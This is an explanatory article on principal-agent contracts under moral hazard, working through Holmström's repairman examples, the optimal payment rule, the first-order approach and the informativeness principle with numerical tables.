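# Principal-agent contracts when effort cannot be observed

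## What is the problem when effort cannot be seen?

Principal-agent theory is the branch of economics that studies delegated work. A principal wants something done and designs the pay, and an agent does the work and decides in private how well to do it. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Bengt Holmström (2016) counts employees, lawyers, doctors and chief executives among the agents. The principal sees a result, but it depends on both the agent's work and luck, and nobody can say for sure how much each contributed. Economists call the agent's unseen choice a hidden action and the problem it causes moral hazard. The second term comes from the insurance trade, where it referred to the power of insured people to change the odds of what they had insured against.

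### The repairman and the order of events

Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) uses a machine repairman as its example. The repairman's care raises the average time until the next breakdown but does not determine when that breakdown happens, so a machine can fail within a week of a careful repair or run for months after a botched one.

First the owner of the machine offers the repairman a contract that sets a payment for every possible running time. The repairman can accept or decline it. If he accepts, he decides how careful to be, and nobody else sees that decision. How long the machine then runs also depends on chance, such as whether a bearing has a hairline crack. When the machine stops, both of them see how long it ran, and the owner pays the amount set in the contract.

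The owner and the repairman are equally well informed when they sign the contract. Each knows the other's preferences, and they hold the same beliefs about how care changes the odds. So the owner can predict how careful the repairman will be under any contract she might offer. But she can't watch him or prove to a court afterwards how careful he was, so a clause ordering him to take care would be worthless. As Laffont and Martimort (2001) explain in their textbook *The Theory of Incentives I*, nobody can write a contract on an action that nobody can verify.

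This is a problem of hidden action, because the owner does not see what the repairman does. In a problem of hidden information, she may see everything he does and still not know the circumstances he is responding to, such as whether the machine needed the expensive part. *The Theory of Contracts* (Hart and Holmström, 1986) takes both terms from Kenneth Arrow.

Let e be effort, x the result in money and s(x) the payment. The owner keeps x − s(x), and her expected profit, E[x − s(x)], is the average of that amount over all the ways luck might turn out. The repairman's utility is u(s(x)) − c(e), the value of the money to him minus the burden of the effort. "Effort" here means any hidden choice that burdens the agent and benefits the principal, and Holmström warns against reading the word literally.

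A workable contract has to meet two conditions. The participation constraint is

E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ Ū,

where "| e" means "given effort e" and Ū is the utility the repairman could get elsewhere. If it fails, he walks away. The incentive constraint is

E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ E[u(s(x)) | e′] − c(e′) for every other effort e′.

If the incentive constraint fails, the agent signs the contract but then chooses a different effort level from the one the owner intended. The owner's problem is to choose the effort level and payment schedule that together maximize her expected profit, subject to the incentive and participation constraints.

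Under the participation constraint, the repairman must come out at Ū or better, so the owner has to pay him more for any extra effort or risk. Holmström remarks that in the model both therefore share an interest in finding the best contract, though not necessarily in practice.

### What risk costs

A risk-averse person prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. In the model, this is because utility, u, rises more and more slowly as pay goes up. Suppose u(pay) = √pay and a coin toss decides whether a worker gets $100 or $900. His average pay is $500. His utility is either 10 or 30, which averages 20, and a sure $400 would also give him 20. So $400 is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure sum he values as much as the gamble. The $100 difference between the average pay and the certainty equivalent is the risk premium. An employer who pays by this coin toss spends $100 more on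 average than one who pays a flat $400, and the worker is no better off.

The premium depends heavily on the spread. It falls to about $21 for a toss between $300 and $700, and to about $5 for one between $400 and $600. Halving the spread cuts the premium to roughly a quarter or a fifth, so tying a little pay to luck is cheap, but the cost rises quickly as more pay depends on it.

The standard model assumes the principal is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average payoff. This is nearly true of a firm with five hundred machines, but not of a man with one income.

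### Insured or exposed

In a simpler version, the repairman is either careful or careless, and the machine either lasts the year or breaks. A careful overhaul gives it an 80% chance of lasting, and a careless one 40%. The machine earns $960 if it lasts and $400 if it breaks, so it earns $848 on average with a careful overhaul and $624 with a careless one. The repairman's utility from pay is √pay. Taking care lowers his utility by 5 units, being careless doesn't lower it, and he can get 15 units elsewhere.

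If the owner could see whether he took care, she would pay him a flat $400 on condition that he did. His utility would be 20 − 5 = 15, the same as from his alternative, and she would keep $448 on average. Economists call this the first-best outcome. No contract does better, because if his pay varied, she would have to add a risk premium and would gain nothing from it.

If she cannot see into the machine room, a flat $400 no longer gets the repairman to be careful. He gets 15 if he is careful and 20 if he is not, so he is careless, and she keeps $224. Hart and Holmström make the general point that constant pay shares the risk perfectly but leads the agent to choose low effort. She can anticipate his carelessness and offer a flat $225 instead, which is just enough for a careless repairman to accept and leaves her $399. In Holmström's 1979 version, a repairman on fixed pay has no reason to supply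 any effort, so average running time, which equals effort, falls to zero.

Many people on salaries work hard, and the model is consistent with this. Holmström treats effort as costly only beyond some base level, and Laffont and Martimort grant that social norms shape behaviour alongside private incentives. "Careless" is best read as describing how a reasonably decent repairman works when taking more care would not affect anything that matters to him.

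At the other extreme, the repairman bears all the risk. He pays the owner a fixed $384 and keeps what the machine earns, which leaves him with $576 or $16. He will be careful, because care gives him 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 4 − 5 = 15 and carelessness only 12. But his pay now averages $464, and $64 of that is a risk premium, which the owner gives up so that he will bear a risk she could have borne herself without a premium. She ends up with $384, less than she gets from paying a careless repairman $225.

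| Contract | Pay if it lasts | Pay if it breaks | Repairman's choice | Average pay | Owner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $400, care visible | $400 | $400 | careful | $400 | $448 |
| Flat $400, care hidden | $400 | $400 | careless | $400 | $224 |
| Flat $225, care hidden | $225 | $225 | careless | $225 | $399 |
| He keeps the result less $384 | $576 | $16 | careful | $464 | $384 |
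| Part of the risk | $506.25 | $100 | careful | $425 | $423 |

The last row shows the kind of compromise that the optimal payment rule generally produces. The repairman is indifferent between care and carelessness, and by convention an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. The outcome is second-best, meaning the best available when the owner cannot contract on effort. It falls $25 short of the first-best because the owner must pay the repairman a risk premium for accepting pay that varies between $506.25 and $100.

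### When hidden effort costs nothing

Hidden effort does not always do damage. Holmström sets out three situations in which the owner reaches the first-best without seeing a thing.

Hidden effort is not a problem if luck plays no part in the result. Suppose a machine always lasts the year if the repairman overhauls it carefully, and always breaks if he doesn't. The owner and a court can then both infer his effort from the result, so she pays him $400 if the machine lasts and nothing if it breaks. In symbols, the wage is u⁻¹(Ū + c(e)), which gives the repairman just enough utility to match his alternative after the cost of his effort. She pays it only when the result reaches the level that first-best effort guarantees.

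Luck also stops mattering if the agent is risk-neutral, because the principal can then sell him the project. Suppose care costs the repairman $100 and his next-best job is worth $300, both measured in money. The owner charges him $448 and he keeps whatever the machine earns. He now gets every dollar his care adds, so he chooses as an owner would and takes care, which adds $224 on average and costs him $100. After paying the fee he has $400 on average, which just covers the cost of care and the value of his next-best job. The owner gets her first-best profit, this time with certainty.

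*Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* (Harris and Raviv, 1979) proved this in general. When the agent is risk-neutral, a contract that lets him keep the result minus a fixed sum does at least as well for both parties as any contract that also depends on his effort and on luck. This owner would therefore gain nothing even from perfect monitoring. But if the machine breaks, it earns only $400 and the agent still owes $448, so the sale is impossible if he cannot be made to pay the $48 difference.

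In the remaining case, an unusual one that economists call moving support, effort shifts the range of possible results (the support). Suppose a fully careful overhaul gives a running time anywhere between 1,000 and 2,000 hours, all equally likely, and cutting care by a tenth shifts the range to between 900 and 1,900. A breakdown at 950 hours proves that the repairman shirked. The owner can therefore pay a flat wage for anything above 1,000 hours and impose a harsh penalty for anything below. A careful repairman is never penalized, so he bears no risk and needs no premium. A repairman who cuts care by a tenth is penalized one time in ten, which deters him if the utility he loses from the penalty is more than ten times what he gains by saving effort.

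A penalty for early breakdowns works only if careful work never produces one. If there is even a small chance that it does, the penalty will sometimes fall on an agent who did nothing wrong, and he will want to be paid for bearing that risk. In Holmström's repairman example, any running time can follow any positive level of care, so the running time cannot prove which level the repairman chose. Holmström showed that when the odds of each result shift smoothly with effort in this way, and the agent dislikes both effort and risk, the second-best is strictly worse than the first-best.

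Unobservable effort does not always make the outcome much worse. Mirrlees (1999), in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, gave conditions under which contracts that depend only on results can come arbitrarily close to the first-best.

### Where the model came from

Insurers knew about moral hazard long before economists did, and tended to see it as a character flaw. Laffont and Martimort credit Kenneth Arrow with bringing the idea into economics in a 1963 article on medical care, and note that he too looked to changes in ethical attitudes for a remedy. Mark Pauly objected in 1968 that there was nothing unethical about it, because people ask for more treatment when it is free, as they would with any other good.

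In a separate line of work in the 1960s, Arrow and Robert Wilson each studied how two parties should share a risk that neither controls. Wilson also asked when a fee could give an agent the same attitude to risk as the principal, so that he would choose what she would have chosen. In 1971, Michael Spence and Richard Zeckhauser added the unseen action to this kind of analysis for insurance, where the insurer cannot tell whether the policyholder takes precautions.

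In *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), Stephen Ross posed the principal's problem in roughly its present form, with a fee that depends on the payoff and a minimum utility that the agent must receive. He argued that simply telling the agent what to do would require the principal to monitor the act, which might be possible in principle but not worth the expense.

He also found that, in a broad class of cases, motivating the agent does not conflict with sharing risk efficiently. But the agent in his model did not dislike work itself. Harris and Raviv pointed out that in the models of Wilson and Ross, the action affects the agent only through the money it brings, so the principal and agent can disagree about risk but not about effort.

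James Mirrlees made the cost of effort central in the mid-1970s, in work that includes the paper on unobservable behaviour, which was not published until 1999. Holmström calls him the first to study in general how to motivate an agent to work diligently. Mirrlees also changed how economists write the problem. Earlier models tracked effort and luck separately and combined them into a result. He instead let the agent choose directly among probability distributions over results, so in the example above, being careful means choosing the 80% chance and being careless means choosing the 40% chance. This lets economists treat the principal's problem as one about evidence, where they compare how likely a result is if the agent worked with how likely it is if he didn't.

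Holmström built on that formulation in 1979. The same year, Shavell's *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship* described how a single fee must both allocate risk satisfactorily and give the agent a reason to work. Holmström and Shavell also considered a principal who sees the result and has some imperfect information about the agent's effort.

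## How does the best contract balance incentives against insurance?

The owner did better by paying the repairman $506.25 or $100 than by insuring him fully or making him bear all the risk. To find a contract like this, economists fix the effort the owner wants and then look for the cheapest payments that lead the agent to choose it. A flat wage is enough for low effort, but the payments for high effort have to be calculated, and the resulting payment rule is the central formula of the theory.

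### The payment rule

Suppose the agent can work hard (H) or slack (L), which costs him cH or cL units of utility. Let fH(x) be the probability of result x if he works hard and fL(x) its probability if he slacks. (If results vary continuously, these are probability densities.) The owner minimizes average pay,

Σ s(x) fH(x),

subject to the participation constraint

Σ u(s(x)) fH(x) − cH ≥ Ū

and the incentive constraint

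Σ u(s(x)) fH(x) − cH ≥ Σ u(s(x)) fL(x) − cL,

where Σ means adding up over all possible results.

Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier. The participation constraint's multiplier, λ, is the rate at which average pay would have to rise if the agent's outside option improved. The incentive constraint's multiplier, μ, is the rate at which average pay would have to rise if the contract had to make him prefer hard work more strongly. Georgiadis solves the problem one result at a time in *Module 5* of his lecture notes on information economics.

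Take some result x and imagine giving the agent a little more utility when it occurs. Let u′ be his marginal utility, the extra utility he gets from one more dollar. A unit of utility then costs the owner 1/u′(s(x)) dollars, and she pays it with probability fH(x). In return, she relaxes the participation constraint by fH(x). She relaxes the incentive constraint by only fH(x) − fL(x), because a slacking agent would also collect the extra utility with probability fL(x). Under the best contract the cost equals the benefit:

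fH(x)/u′(s(x)) = λ fH(x) + μ[fH(x) − fL(x)].

Dividing by fH(x) gives the payment rule:

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − fL(x)/fH(x)].

A risk-averse agent's marginal utility falls as his pay rises, so the left-hand side increases with pay. The agent therefore earns most after results that are much less likely when he slacks than when he works, and least after results that are much more likely. λ sets the general level of pay, and μ sets how much pay varies with the evidence about his effort.

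The multipliers λ and μ are both positive, for reasons Holmström gives in a note to his Nobel lecture. If μ were zero, pay would be the same after every result and the agent would slack off. If λ were zero, the participation constraint would not bind, and the owner could cut the agent's utility by the same amount after every result without changing how much effort the agent chooses.

If the owner can observe effort, the incentive constraint disappears, μ is zero, and the agent gets a fixed wage. All of this assumes a risk-neutral owner. For a risk-averse owner, Holmström replaced the 1 in the numerator of the left-hand fraction with the owner's marginal utility. The best contract then has the owner and agent share the risk even when effort is visible.

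### A worked example

A project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works hard and 0.4 if he slacks. His utility from pay is √pay. Hard work reduces his utility by 2 units, slacking doesn't reduce it, and his outside option gives him 4 units.

If the owner could see his effort, she would pay him a flat $36 for hard work. That gives him 6 − 2 = 4 units, exactly his outside option.

Suppose now that effort is hidden. Let S be his utility from pay after a success and F his utility from pay after a failure. Working hard raises his chance of success by 0.4, so he works hard only if 0.4(S − F) ≥ 2. The gap between S and F must therefore be at least 5, and the owner has no reason to make it larger. He accepts the contract only if 0.8S + 0.2F − 2 ≥ 4, so his utility from pay must average at least 6. When both conditions are just met, S = 7 and F = 2. Pay is the square of utility, so she pays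 him $49 after a success and $4 after a failure.

The agent's pay averages 0.8 × 49 + 0.2 × 4 = $40. The extra $4 over the flat $36 is the risk premium, which only compensates him for the risk and leaves him no better off.

The payment rule gives the same answer. The marginal utility of √pay is 1/(2√pay), so 1/u′ is 2√pay.

| Result | Probability if he works hard | Probability if he slacks | 1 − fL/fH | 2√pay | Pay |
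|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 14 | $49 |
| Failure | 0.2 | 0.6 | −2 | 4 | $4 |

The rule requires 14 = λ + 0.5μ and 4 = λ − 2μ, which gives λ = 12 and μ = 4. Compared with the flat $36, the agent gets $13 more after a success and $32 less after a failure. The penalty is larger than the bonus because failure is stronger evidence of slacking than success is of hard work. Slacking triples the chance of failure, while hard work only doubles the chance of success.

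The owner still has to decide whether hard work is worth $40. She can get slack work for a flat $16, which gives the agent his 4 units. Hard work costs her $24 more on average and raises the chance of success by 0.4, so she gains from it only if a success is worth over $60 more to her than a failure. If she could see his effort, the extra cost would be $36 − $16 = $20, and the threshold would be $50.

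If a success is worth $55, the owner would pay for hard work if she could see it. Because she can't, she settles for slack work and pays the agent a flat wage. The agent bears no risk, so the contract includes no risk premium, and the loss comes instead from the hard work she forgoes.

The risk premium depends on how well the results distinguish hard work from slacking. If a slacking agent succeeded 50% of the time instead of 40%, hard work would raise his chance of success by only 30 percentage points. The gap in utility would then have to grow from 5 to about 6.7, and the premium would rise from $4 to about $7.10.

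### Evidence about a choice the owner already knows

In this example the owner knows that the agent worked hard, because she designed the contract so that he would. When the project fails, she knows he was unlucky, and pays him $4 anyway.

Holmström finds it surprising that the best contract looks as if a statistician had designed it to infer the agent's effort from the result, since there is nothing left to infer by the time the result arrives. He had already conceded in 1979 that this statistical reading was not quite accurate, though he thought it matched how people reason in practice.

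The likelihood ratio matters because the owner wants to make hard work more attractive to the agent than slacking. A dollar promised after a given result does this only to the extent that hard work makes that result more likely. Success is twice as likely when the agent works hard, but failure is three times as likely when he slacks, so a dollar promised after failure would reward slacking. The owner sets the pay before the agent acts, so she needs to know the probability of each result under both effort levels, even though he will choose only one.

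The owner also has to stick to the contract. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, points out that once the agent has done the work, and before anyone knows the result, both sides would gain by renegotiating. In the example, the contract now costs the owner $40 on average, but the agent values it the same as a guaranteed $36, so both would prefer a fixed payment of $38. But an agent who expected to be offered $38 would have no reason to work hard. The contract therefore motivates him only if he believes the owner won't renegotiate, even though his bearing the risk no longer serves a purpose once the work is done.

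### Holmström's repairman

Real agents can usually choose among many levels of effort. For effort that varies continuously, the ratio in the payment rule becomes a rate of change:

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ · [∂f(x|e)/∂e]/f(x|e).

The last term is the proportional change in the probability of result x when the agent works slightly harder. Statisticians call it the score. It is positive for results that become more likely with extra effort and negative for those that become less likely.

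Holmström worked out the rule for a machine repairman. The machine earns money in proportion to its running time x, which follows an exponential distribution whose mean is the repairman's effort, e. The repairman's utility is 2√pay − e², and the owner is risk-neutral. The score is then (x − e)/e², which rises with x, so the repairman earns more the longer the machine runs.

Holmström set λ at ½ and compared visible with hidden effort. With visible effort, the owner pays a fixed ¼ and the repairman supplies an effort of 1. With hidden effort, he supplies only ½ and his pay is

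s(x) = (x/2 + ¼)².

The repairman gets 1/16 if the machine breaks at once, ¼ if it runs for the average time of ½, and just over 1½ if it runs four times as long. Each extra hour adds more to his pay than the one before, and beyond a running time of 1½ it adds more than the machine earns in that hour. Holmström admitted that this curve may look odd for a contract meant to protect the repairman from risk. But short runs are very common under the exponential distribution (about 63% end before the average), so he would face large penalties for them most of the time and, being risk-averse, would want a lot of compensation. The owner therefore keeps the penalties small and motivates him with large bonuses for rare long runs.

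Holmström measured welfare as the owner's profit plus λ times the repairman's utility. This measure falls from ¾ to 9/16 when effort is hidden, even though the repairman's utility rises from 0 to ¾. Holding his utility at ¾ in both cases makes the comparison cleaner. The owner would then ask for an effort of about 0.76 and keep a profit of about 0.32 if effort were visible, compared with about 0.19 when it is hidden.

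Holmström's general proof that the second-best is strictly worse than the first-best turns on showing that μ is positive.

At the owner's optimum, her gain from a little more effort equals μ times the extra incentive needed to get it. That extra incentive is positive because each further unit of effort appeals less to the agent than the last, so μ has the same sign as her gain.

Suppose μ were zero or negative. Under the payment rule, the agent would then get at most a fixed wage after results that extra effort makes more likely, and at least that wage after results that it makes less likely. The owner would therefore gain at least as much from extra effort as she does under a fixed wage, where she keeps the entire increase in output. Because her gain would be positive, μ would have to be positive too, which contradicts the supposition.

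When μ is positive, pay varies with the result, so the agent bears risk that a risk-neutral owner would not mind bearing. The owner would also like the agent to work harder, but inducing more effort would expose the agent to more risk than the extra output is worth.

### The first-order approach

The formula for continuous effort uses a shortcut called the first-order approach. The incentive constraint requires the agent to prefer the intended effort to every other effort, which means infinitely many comparisons. Economists usually replace these with the single condition that he cannot gain by working slightly more or less. In calculus terms, his expected utility has zero slope at the intended effort.

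It works for the repairman because his expected utility from effort e under the contract above is ½ + e − e², which has a single peak at e = ½. If utility has several peaks, the slope is zero at each of them, and the agent will choose the highest, which may not be the one the owner had in mind. In 1979, Holmström assumed that the agent's best choice was unique and said that, regrettably, he had to leave open whether this assumption was valid. Mirrlees had already shown that it can fail.

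Suppose the work in the $49 and $4 example comes in two stages. The first is tedious preparation, which costs the agent 1.6 units of utility and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6. The second is easier, costing another 0.4 units and raising the chance to 0.8. If the owner checks only that the agent won't skip the second stage, a utility gap of 2 between success and failure seems enough. She offers $40.96 after success and $19.36 after failure, and expects to pay $36.64 on average. But after effort costs, the agent gets 4 units of utility if he completes both stages and 5.2 if he does nothing, so he does nothing. The owner must also compare full effort with no effort, which raises the required gap to 5 and brings pay back to $49 and $4.

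Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, proved that the approach is valid under two conditions. The first, the monotone likelihood ratio condition, requires that a better result always be stronger evidence of higher effort. The second requires F(x|e), the probability that the result is x or worse, to be convex in effort, which means that extra effort makes bad results less likely, but at a diminishing rate.

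The agent is sure of at least the pay for the worst result, and each better result adds to it. His chance of earning any given addition rises with effort but, under the convexity condition, by less and less. If every addition is positive, his expected utility from pay therefore also rises by less and less. Subtracting a cost of effort that grows faster and faster leaves a net utility with a single peak. In the two-stage job, effort on preparation raises the chance of success much less, per unit of utility given up, than effort on the second stage does, but the argument needs the reverse.

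Stole describes a circularity in the proof that the first-order approach is valid. The proof works only if pay rises with results, which requires μ to be positive, but Holmström assumes the first-order approach is valid when he argues that μ is positive. Mirrlees had found the same pair of conditions earlier, but his proof had a gap. Rogerson avoided the circularity by relaxing the problem further. He required only that the agent not want to work less, which guarantees that μ is not negative, and then showed that at the solution the agent doesn't want to work more either.

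The convexity condition is very restrictive. If the result is effort plus random noise, it requires the density of the noise to keep rising up to the noise's largest possible value, so a large stroke of luck is more likely than a small one. The bell curve does not satisfy it. In *Distributions for the first-order approach to principal-agent problems*, LiCalzi and Spaeter reported that economists had known of only one nontrivial distribution that met both conditions, and added two families of their own.

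Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, objected to convexity partly for this reason. He also showed that the two conditions don't work when the principal observes more than one relevant measure, as in much of the literature after Holmström. His alternatives restrict the agent's attitude to risk as well as the odds. Stole gives the example of output that follows a Poisson distribution and an agent whose dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on his wealth.

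But Azevedo and Wolff (2025) argue in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* that Jewitt's conditions require the payment formula to hold at every level of output, which rules out any floor under pay. With bell-curve output and logarithmic utility, the conditions appear to hold, but without a floor no best contract exists, because any contract can be improved with a harsher penalty for a rarer disaster. The first-order approach is then only vacuously valid, since there is no best contract that it could fail to find.

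Azevedo and Wolff restore the floor and show that, for a broad class of odds with a monotone likelihood ratio, the shortcut is valid for any agent whose outside option is good enough. An agent with poor alternatives will accept a contract that pays nothing until output is fairly high, and under such a contract he may do as well by giving up as by working. If he has better alternatives, the owner has to pay him over a wider range of results, and giving up becomes less attractive compared with the intended effort.

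Their theorem does not establish how good the outside option must be for the shortcut to work, so much of the evidence comes from examples. In the main one, output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $50,000, and the agent has logarithmic utility and $50,000 of wealth. The shortcut fails when his outside option is worth minus $1,000 and holds at every positive value they plot, up to $50,000. It does worse when output has a fat-tailed distribution, where extreme results are more common and the likelihood ratio is not monotone. In one such example, it fails at every outside option that leaves the principal a profit. For ordinary jobs with fairly well-behaved output, the older conditions probably made the shortcut look less reliable than it is.

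### Hart and Grossman's two-step method

Hart and Grossman (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, do not use the shortcut. For each level of effort, they first find the lowest average pay that gets the agent to choose it. They then subtract that pay from the average output the effort produces, and pick the effort with the largest difference. The owner in the worked example compared $40 for hard work with $16 for slack work in the same way.

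The first step is hard to solve in dollars because the utility function is curved. Hart and Grossman therefore let the principal choose how much utility the agent gets after each result, and work out the dollars afterwards. Every constraint is then a weighted sum of utilities. The cost of providing utility is convex, since each further unit takes more dollars than the last. Minimizing a convex cost under linear constraints is a standard problem with reliable solution methods, and the constraints can compare the intended effort with every alternative.

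Some levels of effort are impossible to induce. In the two-stage job, suppose the owner wants the agent to do the preparation and then stop. He will start only if his utility is at least 8 higher after success than after failure, but he will stop after the preparation only if that gap is no more than 2. No contract meets both conditions, so the owner can get both stages of work or neither.

With many possible efforts, the payment rule acquires a separate μ for each alternative that the agent finds equally tempting:

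1/u′(s(x)) = λ + Σ μⱼ[1 − f(x|eⱼ)/f(x|e*)],

where e* is the intended effort and eⱼ is one of the alternatives. The agent's pay then depends on how the result compares with what each tempting alternative would have produced.

Later work has made this route more practical. Ke and Ryan (2018), in *A general solution method for moral hazard problems*, developed a method for problems that have a monotone likelihood ratio but may fail the other requirements of the first-order approach. Azevedo and Wolff use a simpler procedure, which starts by solving the problem with the first-order approach and finding the effort the agent would most prefer to switch to. If he would gain by switching, they add a constraint against it and solve again, repeating until he has no profitable switch. In their tests this took between 3 and 14 milliseconds. When the first-order approach fails, the main difficulty now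 is writing down a neat formula, since a computer can still find the contract.

### When more output earns less pay

The best contract doesn't always pay more for better results, even if hard work always improves the odds of getting them. Stole gives an example with three levels of output. The last column shows what the agent would earn with the preferences from the worked example, where the agent gets √pay units of utility, loses 2 units by working hard, and could get 4 units elsewhere.

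| Output | Probability if he works hard | Probability if he slacks | 1 − fL/fH | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.25 | $31.30 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.4 | −3 | $1.40 |
| High | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | $53.10 |

If the agent works hard, output is more likely to be at least middling (a probability of 0.6, against 0.5 if the agent slacks) and much more likely to be high. But slacking makes a middling result four times as likely and a low result only slightly more likely. The owner therefore punishes a middling result severely and a low one only slightly.

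Holmström describes a more natural case, in which output clusters around one level in bad times and a higher level in good times. Hard work shifts both clusters up a little. An output at the top of the lower cluster suggests that the agent worked hard in bad times, while a somewhat larger output at the bottom of the higher cluster suggests that the agent slacked in good times, so the best contract pays more for the smaller output.

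The monotone likelihood ratio condition rules such cases out. It requires fH(x)/fL(x) to rise with x, so that higher output is always better evidence of hard work. Stole's example violates it because the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.25 before rising to 5. When the condition holds, the right-hand side of the payment rule rises with output, and so does the agent's pay. Many familiar distributions meet the condition, including a bell curve whose average is the agent's effort. Fat-tailed distributions may not, because under them a spectacular result is due more to luck than to effort.

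With more than two effort levels, the condition no longer guarantees that pay rises with output. The owner may have to deter the agent from choosing a higher effort than she wants as well as a lower one, and a very good result is evidence of the higher effort. Without further assumptions, Hart and Grossman could prove very little about the shape of pay except that it cannot fall over the whole range of output. Adding a version of Rogerson's convexity condition makes pay rise with output again.

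Holmström considers pay that falls as output rises empirically implausible. Agents can often destroy or hide what they produce, which is one reason not to expect such contracts in practice. In Stole's example, a worker with a middling output would earn $31.30 instead of $1.40 by throwing some of it away. An owner who cannot prevent this has to ensure that pay never falls as output rises, and give up whatever she could have gained by tying pay more closely to what output indicates about effort.

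## Which measures should pay depend on?

So far the owner has based pay on the result alone. She could often find out more, for instance by sending an inspector or by looking at how similar projects fared. Any such measure also depends partly on luck, so using it exposes the agent to a second source of risk. In the basic model, the owner still gains by using a measure, however unreliable, if it adds any evidence about effort and costs nothing to collect.

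### An inspector's report

In the worked example, the agent earned $49 after a success and $4 after a failure, and the owner paid a risk premium of $4. Suppose an inspector also looks at the work and files a report. The report is good with probability 0.75 if the agent works hard and 0.25 if he slacks, and the inspector's errors are independent of the project's luck. The payment rule now sets a wage for each of the four combinations of project result and report.

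| Result and report | Probability if he works hard | Probability if he slacks | fL/fH | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, good report | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | $41.66 |
| Success, bad report | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 | $32.80 |
| Failure, good report | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | $36.00 |
| Failure, bad report | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 | $2.68 |

The agent's pay now averages $37.09, so the premium has fallen from $4 to about $1.09. He earns close to the flat $36 unless the project fails and the report is bad, which happens to a hard worker one time in twenty and to a slacker nearly half the time. When the project fails but the report is good, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and he gets exactly the $36 he would earn if the owner could see his effort.

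With these preferences there is a short formula for the premium. Pay is the square of utility, so average pay is the square of average utility plus the variance of utility. The participation constraint fixes the average at 6, which makes the variance the premium. The cheapest contract that makes hard work worthwhile has a premium of

c²/Var(fL/fH),

where c is the utility cost of hard work (2 units here) and the variance is the one that arises when the agent works hard. The likelihood ratio has a variance of 1 when the owner sees only the result, and about 3.67 when she also sees the report. If the inspector is barely better than a coin toss, and gives a good report with probability 0.55 to a hard worker and 0.45 to a slacker, the variance is about 1.08. The premium is then about $3.70, which still saves the owner 30 cents.

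### The informativeness principle

An additional measure y is valuable if and only if, for some values of the result x, the likelihood ratio fL(x, y)/fH(x, y) depends on y as well as on x. Economists call this general rule the informativeness principle, and Holmström and Shavell each published it in 1979.

Holmstrom proved it by starting from a contract that ignores the report and changing it slightly. In the example, suppose the owner adds 0.1 units of utility after a success if the report is good and takes away 0.3 if it is bad. A hard worker gets three good reports for every bad one, so he breaks even on average. A slacker who succeeds by luck gets one good report for every three bad ones, so he loses 0.2 units on average. Slacking is now less attractive, so the owner can narrow the gap between pay for success and pay for failure. This saves her about 31 cents, while the new risk from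 the report costs her about 2 cents.

If she halves the adjustment, the saving falls by about half, but the cost, like other risk premiums, falls by about three quarters. So no matter how unreliable the report is, a small enough adjustment saves more than it costs.

Now suppose the inspector never visits. He looks up the result and tosses a coin to decide what to write. Once the owner knows the result, his report is no evidence of effort. In symbols,

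f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) h(y | x),

where h, the probability of each report given the result, does not depend on effort. Statisticians then call the result a sufficient statistic for effort. Any contract that used such a report could instead pay, after each result, the one sum that gives the agent the same average utility. He would behave as before, and the owner would save the premium for a pointless gamble. For the same reason, she gains nothing by adding a lottery to his pay.

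### Evidence about luck

The inspector's report is evidence about the agent's work. Other measures help the owner judge the agent's effort from a result because they are evidence about his luck.

Suppose the market is good or bad with equal probability. An agent who works hard succeeds 90% of the time in a good market and 70% in a bad one, while an agent who slacks succeeds 60% of the time in a good market and 20% in a bad one. The overall chances are still 80% and 40%. If the owner can observe the market, the best contract pays $53.35 for a success in a bad market and $43.67 for a success in a good one. It pays $8.74 for a failure in a bad market and $0.27 for a failure in a good one. The premium falls from $4 to about $3.65, even though the agent has no influence on the market.

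Relative performance evaluation judges an agent against others in the same market, because their results are often the best evidence of market conditions. If all of a salesman's colleagues also had a poor year, his own poor year is weak evidence that he slacked.

Basing a salesman's pay partly on his colleagues' sales seems to conflict with the controllability principle in accounting, which says people should be judged only on what they control. Holmström argues that the principle, properly read, means paying people on the most informative measure available. A salesman's own sales already depend on things outside his control, and comparing them with his colleagues' sales removes some of that luck. Holmström also warns that colleagues who compete for pay may stop helping each other, or may collude.

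Holmström's repairman is another example. Suppose the machine can also fail because of a part he doesn't maintain, and the owner can tell which part failed. For any given running time, the repairman earns more if the other part failed. The formula then pays him as if the machine had run longer by the average life of the parts he maintains. If the other part fails at once, he gets exactly the flat wage the owner would pay if she could see his effort, because the breakdown is no evidence about his effort.

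### Deductibles and delayed pay

The same logic applies to insurance. Suppose good locks halve the chance of a burglary but don't affect what burglars take. A burglary is then evidence of poor locks, and equally strong evidence whether the loss is $5,000 or $50,000. The best policy from a risk-neutral insurer therefore has a fixed deductible for any burglary and covers the rest. If precautions also affect the size of losses, as careful driving presumably does, the policyholder should normally bear part of the larger losses too.

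Kenneth Arrow had already shown that deductibles could be optimal, but in a model without moral hazard. They can arise there because insurers add a loading to the premium.

Some evidence about effort arrives late. A loan officer's care may show only when borrowers repay or default, so the best contract delays part of the pay until then. Holmström applies this to chief executives and calls it clearly unsound that companies in the 1990s let them sell their incentive options so quickly. He thinks vesting periods, the time executives must wait before they can sell, may still be too short.

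### When a measure is worth its cost

The informativeness principle applies to measures that cost nothing. In the example, inspecting every project cuts the premium by $2.91, so it is worthwhile only if each visit costs less than that. If the inspector visits only failed projects, the premium still falls by $2.82. When the agent works hard, only one project in five needs a visit, so these inspections are worthwhile if each costs less than about $14. Inspecting only successful projects would cut the premium by just 84 cents.

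Most of the benefit comes from failures, because a failure followed by a bad report is nine times as likely if the agent slacks. Holmström observed that organizations often investigate only when results are bad, and took this as a sign that skipping the other investigations saves more than the lost information is worth.

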